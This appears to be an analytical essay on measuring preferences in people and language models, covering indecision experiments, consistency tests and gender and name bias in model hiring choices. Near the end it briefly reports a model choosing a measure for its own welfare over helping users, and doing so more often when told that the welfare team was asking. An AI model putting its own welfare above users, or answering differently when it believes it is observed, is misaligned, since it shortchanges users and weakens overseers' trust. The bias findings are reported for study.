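Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested for indecision by making it costly to delay a choice. They offered people a sure gain or a lottery with two equally likely gains. A person could commit to either option immediately and receive a small extra gain, or give up the extra and choose at a second session a week later. Someone who is indifferent should commit, because either option will do and committing earns the extra. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted a person as indecisive about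 a pair when she postponed despite being offered the extra for either option.

They found significant indecision. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, adds that the amount was stable across lotteries of different riskiness. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that the result depends on taking a wish to wait as a sign that the person has no ranking. Someone might also wait because she expects to learn something about her finances during the week.

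In a later experiment, *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed people all 26 lists of two to five headsets that can be made from a set of five. Some people had to choose a headset from every list. Others could put off choosing for a fee of £1 or £0.50, and about a third of them did so at least once. Of the 128 people who had to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of the 154 who could put off choosing.

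Part of that gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the rate at which random choosers would have passed the consistency test on the same lists, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4. A comparison by personality is more persuasive. Among people who had to choose, 70% of those who scored as decisive on a questionnaire were consistent, but only 47% of the indecisive were. Among people who could defer, 72% of the decisive and 78% of the indecisive were consistent.

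In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had each of 639 participants compare gambles 50 times with the answers "exactly the same" and "I don't know" available, and 50 times without them. Although 39% answered "I don't know" at least once, they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. When forced to choose, participants violated transitivity far more often. Transitivity is the rule that someone who ranks X above Y and Y above Z must rank X above Z. Indifference and indecision explained about a third of these violations.

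Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95% of participants at least once reported a strict preference in one setting and the opposite preference in the other. These reversals were most common on the questions where other people most often said they didn't know, which suggests that many people were undecided without realising it. Nielsen and Rigotti still conclude that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple settings. When they made the gambles more complex, the share of participants who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%.

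Cettolin and Riedl let people bet on drawing their chosen colour from an urn with a known mix of red and black balls or from one with an unknown mix. They made graded improvements by changing the known urn from all red to all black over 21 rows, five balls at a time. In each row, people could also say they were indifferent and let a fair random device decide. Someone with a complete ranking should do this in at most one row, because five more winning balls should break the tie. About half the participants did it in several rows.

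When the alternative was a sure payment instead of an unknown urn, hardly anyone chose the random device more than once. With the unknown urn, people seem to have chosen it repeatedly because they couldn't decide how good the urn was, not just because they were careless or missed a difference of five balls.

### People who change their answers

Repeating a question is the simplest way to look for a tie, but people also change their answers for other reasons. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between two gambles. Each question appeared four times, spread out among the others. One of those times, the student could also pay one token, worth five cents, to have a computer flip a coin between the gambles. Later the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that each would be repeated.

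When the repetitions were spread out, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question. Even when the repetitions came in a row, 71% did, and 29% paid for a coin flip at least once.

Indifference doesn't explain these results well. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a coin flip, since she could take either gamble and keep the token. Exact ties should also be rare, but on each of the four questions without an obvious winner, 39% to 51% of students changed their answer when the repetitions were spread out. The gambles' average payouts differed by 5.5 to 7.25 tokens in three of these questions. At most 6% changed their answer on a question outside this group, where one gamble was better by only half a token on average but never paid less than the other. So even a tiny difference in value can settle a choice if the better option has no drawback.

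Most of the students who said they had switched when the questions came in a row said they did so deliberately, often to hedge. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) later held one option fixed while varying the other, and found that people chose to randomise over very large ranges of values (*Ranges of Randomization*). *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) traces deliberate randomisation to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

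A language model questioned in separate conversations doesn't remember its earlier answers, so hedging across repetitions can't plausibly explain why they vary. Split answers reflect the probabilities set by the prompt, which makes them simpler to interpret than a person's. But a person's switching also helps reveal which choices are hard, whereas a model can repeat the same answer every time without having a ranking.

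### A graded bonus for a language model

A researcher can combine Savage's bonus with the graded list:

1. Pick an improvement, such as a higher salary, and check in both orders that the model takes the improved option over the original.
2. Add bonuses of several sizes to one option, and then to the other. The smallest should be barely noticeable and the largest should make the choice obvious.
3. Ask about every version in both orders, using logits or many samples.
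4. Plot the order-averaged share against the bonus. Also plot $d$, the preference in logits with position bias removed.

As an invented example, suppose a model chooses between a museum job and a laboratory job that both pay $50,000. Each extra $500 is worth 1 logit. If the jobs are incomparable, raises of up to $1,000 make no difference, and each $500 beyond that is worth 1 logit. These are the order-averaged shares for the museum job:

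| | Lab +$2,000 | Lab +$500 | No bonus | Museum +$500 | Museum +$2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, no position bias | 2% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 98% |
| Indifferent, position bias of 3 logits | 13% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Prefers the museum job by 1 logit, no bias | 5% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| Same preference, masked by a bias of 3 logits | 25% | 50% | 55% | 63% | 94% |
| Incomparable, answers at random | 12% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
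| Complete position lock | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The most useful feature of the curve is the point where it crosses 50%. An indifferent model's curve crosses at a bonus of zero, while the curve of a model that prefers the museum job crosses where the laboratory job pays $500 more. Position bias makes the curve shallower but doesn't move the crossing point, as long as it favours the first position equally for both jobs. The researcher can therefore measure the masked preference in dollars, even though the model picks the museum job only 55% of the time without a bonus.

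Incomparability produces a flat stretch instead of a single crossing point, but strong position bias can produce one too. With a bias of 5 logits, an indifferent model's share stays between 47% and 53% for any raise up to $1,000 on either side. Plotting $d$ distinguishes the two cases, because over that range $d$ rises steadily from −2 to 2 if the model is indifferent and stays at zero if the jobs are incomparable. Under complete position lock, samples show the same letter at every bonus, so the researcher needs logits to see whether the content has any effect.

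This test can still mislead. A model may react weakly to salary in general, which makes the middle of the curve look flat. Testing larger bonuses helps distinguish this from incomparability, because a weak reaction gives a shallow slope throughout, while incomparability gives a flat stretch with a steeper slope on either side. The model may also favor a round figure like $50,000, so the starting salary should vary. Finally, a raise is an odd reward for a language model, so if the question is about the model's own preferences, the improvement should be something it reliably chooses in other comparisons, such as helping more people.

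A fixed tie-breaking habit is harder to detect. Suppose the jobs are incomparable and the model always answers "museum" in such cases. The curve will then jump from low to high when the laboratory's bonus falls to about $1,000, just as it would if the model strictly preferred the museum job by that amount. If renaming the museum job a gallery job moved the jump to the other end of the range, that would show the model had been choosing by name.

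A researcher could run the same procedure on GPT-4o's choice between the car and $3,000.

### Three pairs and a coin

The other kind of test looks for contradictions. If a model must choose between each pair from a parrot, a kayak and a car, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible sets of answers. Six fit a ranking and two are cycles, such as choosing the parrot over the kayak, the kayak over the car, and the car over the parrot. A model that tosses a fair coin for each pair will therefore produce a cycle one time in four on average.

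Mazeika and colleagues sampled random triads of outcomes and found that cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% for the largest. Coin tosses can't have produced most of those answers. But they could still have produced many of them. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal tiers of 100, always picks from the higher tier, and tosses a coin within a tier. Only triads from a single tier can form a cycle, so the cycle rate is

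$$\frac{99}{499} \times \frac{98}{498} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 0.98\%$$

Yet this model chooses at random for nearly 20% of all pairs. A low cycle rate shows that a model distinguishes broad groups of outcomes, but it provides little evidence about close pairs. Sampling triads from outcomes with similar estimated values would be a harder test.

### The alphabetical chooser

A model could pass consistency tests without having any view about the things described, by always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Its choices would never form a cycle, because alphabetical order is itself a ranking. A utility function that gives earlier words higher values would fit its choices perfectly, and the fitted values would also predict pairs left out of the fit. Swapping the positions or labels of the options would not change its choices. It would do better than any real model on the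 measures of decisiveness, transitivity and fit in *Utility Engineering*, and better than the people choosing headsets.

This is an extreme case, and models' choices clearly respond to content in ways that the alphabet can't explain. But it shows that coherence alone can't distinguish preferences from tie-breaking. Coherence is evidence only against random tie-breaking, and language models often break ties by habit.

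Three further tests would expose the alphabetical chooser:

- **Rewording.** It takes a bicycle over a car, but an automobile over a bicycle.
- **Translation.** In English it takes a cat over a dog. In German it takes the dog, because "Hund" comes before "Katze".
- **Better content.** It takes the laboratory job over the museum job however much the museum pays. It even takes "a car" over "a car and $100", since the shorter phrase comes first.

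Other habits need different tests. A model that always takes the longer description will pass many tests that improve one option's content, because improvements usually add words. Padding the worse option with an irrelevant detail would reveal this habit. A model that takes the larger number will correctly choose a higher salary, but also a 40-minute commute over a 30-minute one. If a model favours pleasant words, translating the options may not help, because the translated words are often just as pleasant. The researcher then needs to describe the more attractive option in plain words.

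A model with a real preference can still fail one of these tests, because a translation or synonym can change the meaning slightly. The alphabetical chooser is easy to identify because its reversals follow spelling rather than meaning. When a real model reverses a choice, the researcher should look for a similar pattern across many pairs before attributing the reversal to a tie-breaking rule.

### How easily would a random chooser pass?

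A consistency test is informative only if choosers without preferences usually fail it. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced a standard way to check this. The analyst simulates consumers who spend their whole budget at random and calculates the test's power as the fraction who fail it (R Documentation, *bronars*).

For choices from short lists, we can calculate the pass rate without simulation. Five options have 120 possible rankings, and each ranking fixes every choice:

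| Choices the test includes | Possible sets of answers | Sets that fit a ranking | Random choosers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 pairs of three options | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| All 6 pairs of four options | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| All 10 pairs of five options | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| All 26 lists of two to five options | 310 billion | 120 | 1 in 2.6 billion |

The last row is the headset experiment, for which Costa-Gomes and colleagues give a similar figure of 1 in 2.83 billion. A person who passes that test was almost certainly not choosing at random. But the alphabetical chooser passes the test in every row, so the test can't detect it. A better benchmark for models would also include simulated choosers that choose by alphabetical order, description length or word familiarity.

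### Why indifference weakens the test

Economists usually apply consistency tests to spending. Suppose a consumer buys bundle $x_i$ at prices $p_i$. If she could have afforded another bundle $x_j$, her choice reveals that $x_i$ is at least as good. If $x_j$ would have left her with money to spare, the choice reveals that $x_i$ is strictly better:

$$p_i \cdot x_j \le p_i \cdot x_i \;\Rightarrow\; x_i \text{ at least as good}, \qquad p_i \cdot x_j < p_i \cdot x_i \;\Rightarrow\; x_i \text{ strictly better}$$

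The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of choices reveals that bundle $x_i$ is at least as good as bundle $x_j$, no choice reveals that $x_j$ is strictly better than $x_i$. GARP allows a cycle made only of "at least as good" relations, because the consumer may value all the bundles equally. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) gives the formal definition.

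Forced choices between a parrot, a kayak and a car involve no prices or budget. If the analyst interprets each choice as "at least as good", no set of answers can violate GARP, because indifference among all three would explain any answers. The analyst can instead treat every choice as a strict preference, as when counting cycles. But then an indifferent model that picks at random looks irrational, and one that picks by habit looks as if it has firm preferences.

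Adding a small bonus to the rejected option can rule out indifference as an explanation for circular choices. Suppose a model chooses the parrot over the kayak plus $10, the kayak over the car plus $10, and the car over the parrot plus $10. If more money is better, each choice reveals a strict preference for the chosen item over the other item without the bonus, and no complete ranking can fit all three choices. Incomparability could still explain them, because a small improvement need not settle a choice between incomparable options. The choices could also be noise, so the researcher should check that the cycle persists under repeated sampling.

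### Spending tests on language models

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the economists' version of the test. They had it divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. They scored its choices with an index that equals 1 when no choices violate GARP. A score of 0.99 means, roughly, that shrinking the budgets by 1% in the comparisons would remove every violation. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in similar experiments.

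Chen and colleagues showed that their test had enough power for their purposes, but *Revealed Rationality* points out that it used only two goods at a time and relatively few budgets. A model can also get a perfect score of 1 by following a simple habit, such as always buying equal amounts of both goods or always spending half its budget on each, as a consumer with a standard textbook utility function would. A near-perfect score therefore shows that the choices were consistent, but the researcher must look at how spending changes with prices to find out whether a default produced them.

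The scores also depend on the setup. According to *Revealed Rationality*, a 2025 study by Wen found that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

That sensitivity suggests a stronger test. Researchers usually check for contradictions within one prompt format, where a model following a fixed habit chooses consistently. They could instead pool a model's choices across several wordings and languages and check them as if a single agent had made them all. The alphabetical chooser would then contradict itself almost immediately, because it would pick the cat over the dog in English but the dog (Hund) over the cat (Katze) in German.

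## When two people are equally qualified, does a lopsided choice show bias?

Fairness researchers deliberately create ties by copying a résumé and changing the name or some other sign of group membership on the copy. They then ask a model which applicant to hire. Researchers test human employers similarly, by sending out matched applications under different names and counting the replies. If a model keeps picking a woman over an equally qualified man, merit can't explain the pattern, so the cause must be either the group cue or the format of the question. Presenting the applicants in both orders keeps a constant position bias from looking like a preference for women.

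That leaves the group cue. The résumés are equally strong by design, but the model may still value women more as candidates. Or it may value the two applicants equally and use gender to break the tie, much as an imaginary user's attitude to risk decided the colour of a phone case.

### Separate questions and direct comparisons

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Federico Marcuzzi and colleagues asked language models about two applicants both together and one at a time. In their toy example, a school needs a maths teacher. They can ask who should be hired, with Mary and James as options A and B, or ask two separate yes-or-no questions, one about hiring Mary and one about hiring James. The main results cover ten open-weight models. The researchers collected 25 answers per prompt at temperature 0.7, presented each comparison in both orders, and by default told the models to reason step by step.

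They measured the lean with a parity gap:

$$PG = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(P^{+}(c) - P^{-}(c)\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of scenarios, and $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the two groups' scores, which add up to 1. In a comparison, each score is the group's order-averaged share. For separate questions, it is the group's rate of "yes" divided by the sum of both groups' rates. If a model always says yes to Mary and says yes to James 80% of the time, the scores are 0.56 and 0.44 and the gap is 0.11. A gap of 0 means parity, and a gap of 1 or −1 means one group always wins.

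The benchmark closest to hiring is DiscrimEvalGen, which describes decisions where being selected always benefits the person. These are the gaps between women and men for seven of the ten models. Positive numbers favour women, except that the columns for separate questions and for a neutral answer show only the size of the gap:

| | Separate questions | Direct comparison | With a neutral answer | Without reasoning | Told to answer randomly |
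|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| OSS-120B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

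A gap of 0.77 means Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman about 88 times in 100. Qwen3.6 chose almost evenly, so models don't always lean heavily one way when they have to compare people.

A larger gender gap in direct comparisons than in separate questions can't show whether the model prefers women or merely defaults to them. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that direct comparisons bring out discrimination that separate questions hide, but we would see the same pattern if gender only broke ties, because a model that can answer yes for both applicants has no tie to break. The scoring also makes separate questions insensitive, since a model that always answers yes for both, or always no for both, gets a gap of 0 even if it slightly favors one applicant.

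Some of the other benchmarks don't present ties in the same sense. In one, the model must say whether a man or a woman is more likely to have written a toxic sentence, and nine of the ten models had gaps of at least 0.85 towards men. This choice is a guess about authorship, so a lopsided result could reflect an estimate that men write more such messages, and it doesn't mean the model favours or disfavours men.

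### Neutral answers, reasoning and claims of randomness

Marcuzzi and colleagues also offered the answer "Prefer not to answer" and report that it rarely changed the remaining preferences by more than 5 percentage points. Their figures don't support this well. The gap changed by at least 5 points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and benchmark, including 15 of the 20 on DiscrimEvalGen and BBQ, a benchmark of stereotypes. For Llama 3.1 70B on DiscrimEvalGen, it fell from 0.77 to 0.33.

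The scoring may explain part of that fall. Llama chose the neutral answer 92% of the time, and a scenario in which every answer is neutral counts as parity. With 25 answers per order, only about two on average would pick a person, so in some scenarios probably none did. The gap could shrink even if the model still chose women just as often whenever it picked someone.

Step-by-step reasoning generally strengthened the lean in comparisons, though not in every model. Llama 3.1 70B's gap was 0.24 when it answered immediately and 0.77 when it reasoned first, while Qwen2.5 32B's gap shrank slightly with reasoning. The researchers also tested three smaller models on 54 versions of each prompt, which combined different wordings and layouts. The gaps varied less between versions when the models reasoned, which makes it less likely that a single wording produced the lean.

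As with the value dilemmas, it's harder to tell whether reasoning creates a lean or uncovers one. Position bias shrinks the parity gap, so the gap could be smaller without reasoning only because immediate answers depend more on position. The same problem affects the finding that larger models lean more. On DiscrimEvalGen, the size of the gender gap had a 0.82 correlation with model size across twelve models, but weaker position bias in the larger models could explain part of that.

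A model's reasoning sometimes includes a claim that it is choosing at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested these claims by searching for words such as "random" and "coin flip" in answers to both orders of a question, then checking whether the model chose the same group both times. Random choices would match 50% of the time. On DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 70B chose the same group 90% of the time, so its choices were plainly not random. OSS-120B did so 39% of the time, which suggests that the order of the options influenced its choices.

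Agreement near 50% wouldn't prove that the model chose at random either. A model that always picked the woman in half the scenarios and always picked option A in the other half would score 50%. The word search was also too broad, since it counted phrases such as "not sure" and "ambiguous", which describe the question and aren't claims of choosing at random.

Telling the models to answer randomly avoids that last problem. Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 0.72, but the newer Qwen3.6 came close to parity on all benchmarks except the one about toxic sentences, and OSS-120B's gap on a benchmark of stereotyped sentences fell from 0.65 to 0.03. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, so an uneven split is unsurprising, but it is worrying that some models lean in a direction that follows gender.

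### Position can hide a gender lean

Yin and colleagues compared the effects of gender and position. They asked three models to choose between a man and a woman with résumés of similar quality, swapping both the order and which résumé carried which name. Each model made 1,024 comparisons at each temperature. GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it chose the candidate in the favoured position in 92.8% of mixed-gender pairs, almost the same as its 93.6% rate for same-gender pairs.

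Gender noticeably affected GPT-4o-mini's choices. In the second-best of four quality tiers, it chose the first candidate 40.6% of the time when she was a woman and 6.2% when he was a man. Averaged over both orders, it chose women 67% of the time. Half the difference between the log-odds of the two first-candidate rates is about 1.16 logits, a lean toward women that would make a model without position bias choose them 76% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku chose women 71% of the time in the best tier, and the same correction leaves that share at 71% because it had little position bias there. With position bias removed, GPT-4o-mini therefore has the larger share instead of the smaller one. The comparison is rough because it pools different names and professions, and the two models may have judged different résumés.

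In the weakest tier, all three models picked the second candidate at least 99% of the time. Women got 50% or 51% of the choices, which could be mistaken for gender parity, but this is another apparent tie that position bias can produce.

Gender can also matter more to applicants than its smaller effect suggests. An employer can even out position bias by shuffling the order of the candidates, but a preference of a few points for one gender disadvantages the same group every time.

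### How a name can pass for a gender

Claude 3 Haiku also favoured some names over others of the same gender. When Yin and colleagues compared "Christopher Taylor" with "Andrew Harris", the model chose Taylor in 82 of 128 trials, or 64% ($p = 0.002$). The researchers picked common names associated with white Americans to avoid differences in race, and paired each name equally often with each résumé.

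In a separate experiment with three candidates at a time, each of 30 names should have won about 32 times. These were Haiku's two most favoured and two least favoured names:

| Name | Wins |
|---|---|
| Christopher Taylor | 62 |
| Megan Anderson | 61 |
| Andrew Harris | 9 |
| Nicole Harris | 8 |

A study that used only the names Christopher Taylor and Nicole Harris would probably find that Haiku discriminates against women, while one that used only Andrew Harris and Megan Anderson would probably find that it discriminates against men. Yin and colleagues used only four men's names and four women's names in their gender comparisons, and they acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular names.

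How many names are enough? Suppose names of the same gender differ in appeal with a standard deviation of $s$ logits. A study that draws $k$ names at random for each gender will then have a standard error from names alone of

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

If $s$ is 0.3, two random names of the same gender will typically split about 58 to 42. The table shows how lopsided the result for men and women could look, 95% of the time, if gender had no effect:

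| Names per gender | Share for women if only names matter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% to 70% |
| 4 | 40% to 60% |
| 10 | 43% to 57% |
| 40 | 47% to 53% |

Under the same assumption, a study needs about 35 names per gender for an 80% chance of detecting a true lean of 55 to 45. As with wordings, thousands of repeats can't make up for too few names, so the analysis has to use the number of names, not the number of answers, as the sample size.

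Studies vary widely in how many names they use. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used three first names for each gender within a racial or ethnic group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) both used 40. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) combined first names and surnames into at least 670 full names for each combination of race and gender.

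If the women's names in a study are older on average than the men's, the age effect will look like a gender effect, however many names the study uses. In the regression from *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, whether a name was popular in the 1980s or the 2010s affected Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, more than the name's gender did (coefficients of 0.64 and 0.44 in absolute value). *Fairness Is Not Enough* adds that names can signal class, region and when a family immigrated. Researchers can match the lists on such traits or state the applicants' gender outright, though an explicit label may also let the model detect that it is being tested.

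### Hiring studies disagree about the direction

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés with men's and women's names. The models were up to three times more likely to hire the women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. Whether a study finds bias for or against women can therefore depend on whether it measures hiring or pay.

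Keita and colleagues found a pay gap in the same direction when models judged each application alone. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into matched versions for men and women and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men, both when it played a recruiter and when it played a senior HR expert.

However, the versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. The men's applications used words such as "technical" and the women's used words such as "understanding", to imitate how people often describe candidates. When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions.

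A salary estimate is useful evidence because the model can give matched applications the same number. Tie-breaking therefore can't explain a consistent gap between them. The gap still may not reflect how much the model values men and women, because the model could be predicting what employers would pay them.

Averages can also hide preferences that run in opposite directions. In direct comparisons in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models ranked men's résumés higher than women's for Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but lower for Indian and Malay candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested models on Japanese résumés, suggests that gendered language in job descriptions could also change the direction of the bias.

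Newer models don't all lean. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had nine models compare equally qualified Black and white men and women. In forced choices, the models selected white men least often overall, but GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. The researchers also let the models abstain. These are the results for equally qualified men and women applying to be wind turbine technicians:

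| | Chose the man | Chose the woman | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 49% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5 still made a choice in a third of these pairs, but its choices didn't favour either gender. For software engineers, it abstained every time.

### Is a group-based tie-break discrimination?

Suppose a model always picks the better-qualified candidate, but chooses the woman more often when a man and a woman are equally qualified. Some would call this only a tie-break, because the employer never loses the stronger applicant and the imbalance tells us little about how the model would treat a better-qualified man. Yin and colleagues take a similar view of the order in which options appear, calling tie-breaking relatively harmless compared with an order effect that makes a model choose a worse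 option.

The objection is that a tie-break based on group membership is discrimination, whatever its cause. Suppose Llama 3.1 70B chose between a hundred pairs of equally qualified finalists, each with one man and one woman. If it favored women as often as it did on DiscrimEvalGen, about 88 women and 12 men would get the jobs. Men who applied to other employers using the same model would face the same disadvantage. And because the finalists are equally qualified, the employer could toss a coin instead without hiring worse candidates.

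Both positions can be right. A tendency to favor one of two equally qualified people is weak evidence about what the model values, but strong evidence that the two have unequal chances. An auditor can therefore check whether a hiring system treats applicants equally without first determining its preferences. Castleman and colleagues expect many applicants for competitive jobs to differ only slightly, so a bias confined to close decisions could still affect many people.

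Some results suggest that the lean mostly disappears when merit differs. In Marcuzzi's study, Qwen3.6 had a gap of 0.34 towards stereotypical answers on BBQ when the text didn't settle the question. When the text supplied a correct answer, no model's gap exceeded 0.05. This evidence is indirect, because BBQ measures reliance on stereotypes, not choices between applicants. The correct answer was also a stated fact, which is easier to follow than a small advantage on a résumé.

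Castleman and colleagues tested differences in merit by giving one applicant one to three extra qualifications. GPT-5 picked the less qualified applicant in under 1% of these pairs, and most of its errors were abstentions. A group cue could therefore rarely have overridden a difference in merit.

Their results for all models together are less reassuring. They describe the error rates as similar across groups when qualifications differed, and contrast this with the gaps they found between equals. But the gaps between equals came from explicit cues, such as an award from a professional association for one group. With names as the only cue, the comparison looks different:

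| Group of the candidate who benefited | Wrongly chosen over an equal | Stronger rival not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10% | 39% |
| White women | 11% | 42% |
| Black men | 11% | 44% |
| Black women | 12% | 46% |

The groups differ by 2 percentage points when the candidates are equal and by 7 when they aren't. White men benefited least in both cases. The last column includes abstentions, so it doesn't show how often the model chose the weaker candidate. Still, these figures don't support the idea that group differences appear only in ties.

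### How much merit offsets the lean?

A better way to measure the lean is to find how much extra merit would cancel it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 20 models trained to follow instructions choose between applicants for 177 occupations. The applicants in each pair differed in qualifications, and their résumés stated gender, race and disability outright, so individual names couldn't affect the results. Each model made 70,800 choices.

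The researchers estimated how much each attribute changed the log-odds of selection. Being a woman added 0.119, a year of education added 0.122 and a year of work experience added 0.522. To offset the average lean towards women, a man would therefore need about one more year of education but less than three more months of experience ($0.119/0.522 \approx 0.23$ years), because the models gave a year of education much less weight than a year of experience. Being Black raised the log-odds about as much as two more months of experience, and having a disability lowered them about as much as a month and a half less experience.

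Applying these estimates to two candidates who differ only in gender and experience gives the following chances:

| Extra experience of the stronger candidate | Chosen if a man facing a woman | Chosen if a woman facing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% |
| 1 year | 60% | 66% |
| 3 years | 81% | 84% |
| 5 years | 92% | 94% |

The lean matters most in close decisions, but it extends beyond exact ties. But part of this pattern is an assumption of the formula, which adds the same 0.119 for women whatever the difference in merit. A lean that existed only in near-ties would also produce a positive average. To rule that out, the researchers would need to estimate the lean separately for pairs with large differences in merit.

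Measuring the lean in months of experience also changes how to read the paper's title. In matched pairs of models, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant multiplied the advantage for women by about five on the log-odds scale. It also multiplied the effect of experience by more than four, so the experience needed to offset the lean rose only from about 3.3 to 3.8 months. Most of the amplification for gender came from models becoming more responsive to everything on the résumé. Position bias also distorts this measure less, because it shrinks the effects of gender and experience by roughly the same factor.

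A single average can still hide how the effect of merit differs between groups. Wang and colleagues found that the models gave women more credit than men for the same skills and experience, so the advantage for women grew with their qualifications and shrank when applicants had no work history. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that its baseline model explained 90% of the variation in a language model's scores for freelancers, but that the weight given to qualities such as experience depended on the candidate's group. A language model might therefore show no preference between a man and a woman with identical résumés of middling quality, even if it treats strong men and strong women differently.

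An auditor can test this with the graded bonus from the previous section. The auditor first checks that one extra month of experience changes the model's choice when both applicants are the same gender. The auditor then gives the model identical résumés for a man and a woman, and adds one month of experience to whichever candidate it disfavours, then two, and so on up to six. If gender only breaks exact ties, one month should be enough to reverse the choice. If the model keeps choosing the woman until the man has three more months, it is giving gender about as much weight as three months of experience. The test needs many names, both orders of presentation, and résumés of several levels of quality.

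## Do the measured preferences carry over to other settings and to behaviour?

A model can choose the same option however the options are swapped, relabelled or reworded, and still choose differently when someone else asks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test in which the model was asked whether it would prefer a measure for its own welfare or helping someone. Over 30 versions of each question, with varied wording and order, the model departed from its own majority answer only 8% of the time. Yet it chose the welfare measure over minor helpfulness, such as saving a user several hours, 59% of the time when the question was plain and 83% (91% in another passage of the card) when the prompt said that Anthropic's welfare team was asking. With the same change of prompt, the older Claude Opus 4.6 went from 47% to 80%.

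The 8% is an average, so it doesn't rule out ties either. If a model picked between two options at random 30 times, about 43% of its answers would differ from its majority answer. Nearly a fifth of the model's choices could therefore be random if the rest never varied.

In every format check, the model is still answering a question about which option is better. A model that has learned how people usually answer such questions will give consistent answers, even if the resulting ranking doesn't influence anything else it does. Researchers have therefore put the same choice inside other tasks and checked whether the ranking affects what models do.

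### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Filip Trhlik and colleagues gave five models identical pairs of options in five settings. One was the bare question, which they call neutral. In the others, they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and instructed it to reason within that task before answering A or B. The experiments produced more than 1.2 million decisions.

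In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. Each model judged every pair 20 times in each order and setting. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether any two settings gave different results. The difference was significant in 37% of the 300 tests, while chance alone would produce about 5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting altered the results in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the temperature.

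Some of these changes can't be changes in preference. Questions about life expectancy have right answers, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to them differed significantly between settings in six of the ten pairs. The setting must have affected how the model judged the facts, perhaps for countries with similar figures.

Compared with their averages across settings, all five models leaned toward the Global North when asked the neutral question and toward the Global South when writing a vlog. A researcher who used only the neutral question would have reported the lean toward the Global North as a property of the models.

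### What the order filter removes

The main country test used only order-consistent answers, meaning that the model chose the same country in both orders. About 80% of trials passed this filter. It gives good protection against position bias. With a preference of $v$ logits for country X over country Y and a bias of $b$ toward the first option, the odds among the remaining trials are

$$\frac{P(\text{X both times})}{P(\text{Y both times})} = \frac{\sigma(v+b)\,\sigma(v-b)}{\sigma(-v-b)\,\sigma(-v+b)} = e^{2v}$$

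The filter cancels out position bias, so if the Reddit setting changed only that bias, the filtered results would stay the same. Position bias is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 37%. The filter also doubles the preference on the logit scale, so a model that would choose X 60% of the time without position bias chooses it in 69% of the trials that pass.

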